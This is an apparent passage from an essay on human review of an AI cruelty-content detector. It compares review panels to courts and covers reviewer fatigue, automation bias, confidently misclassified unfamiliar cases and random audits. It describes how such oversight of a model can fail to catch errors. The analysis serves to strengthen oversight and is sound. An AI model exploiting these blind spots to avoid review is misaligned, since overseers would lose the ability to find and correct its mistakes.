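- **A narrow vote can become a firm rule.** Donoghue won by three votes to two. A panel on cruelty should record its split and the minority's reasons, as courts do.
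- **Courts decide only the disputes that people bring.** Reviewers would likewise see only what the detector hands them.
- **The recorded reason may not be the real one.** Some judges have described deciding by hunch and finding their reasons afterward.

Courts also have authority that a company's reviewers lack. Litigants can appeal, and a legislature can change the law. Reviewers may decide cases about cruelty consistently while the people affected have no way to challenge those decisions.

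### When reviewers or detectors fail

Reviewers get tired, which can make them less accurate. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy fell from about 83% early in the morning to 72% late in the morning. Their proposed system tracks how often an expert has recently been right and hands over fewer cases when accuracy drops. It did better than ordinary methods in tests with simulated experts. But it needs feedback on whether the expert was right, and judgments about cruelty have no test like a biopsy to confirm them.

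Reviewers may also defer to the model, a habit known as automation bias. If the experts in the worked example adopted the model's answer on half the cases they received, whether or not it was right, the gain would fall from 8.9 right answers to about 4.5. The developer can hide the model's answer until reviewers have given their own, though this takes more of their time.

Handing cases back to people doesn't help when nothing marks a case as unfamiliar. The comedy practice is close to a training example, and models that share the wrong rule could all classify it with high confidence, so no reviewer would then see it.

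A developer can look for such failures by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases the model kept. In the worked example, only 20 of those 875 cases are unfamiliar, so a random sample of 100 would contain two or three of them, and the model would have got about one of those wrong.
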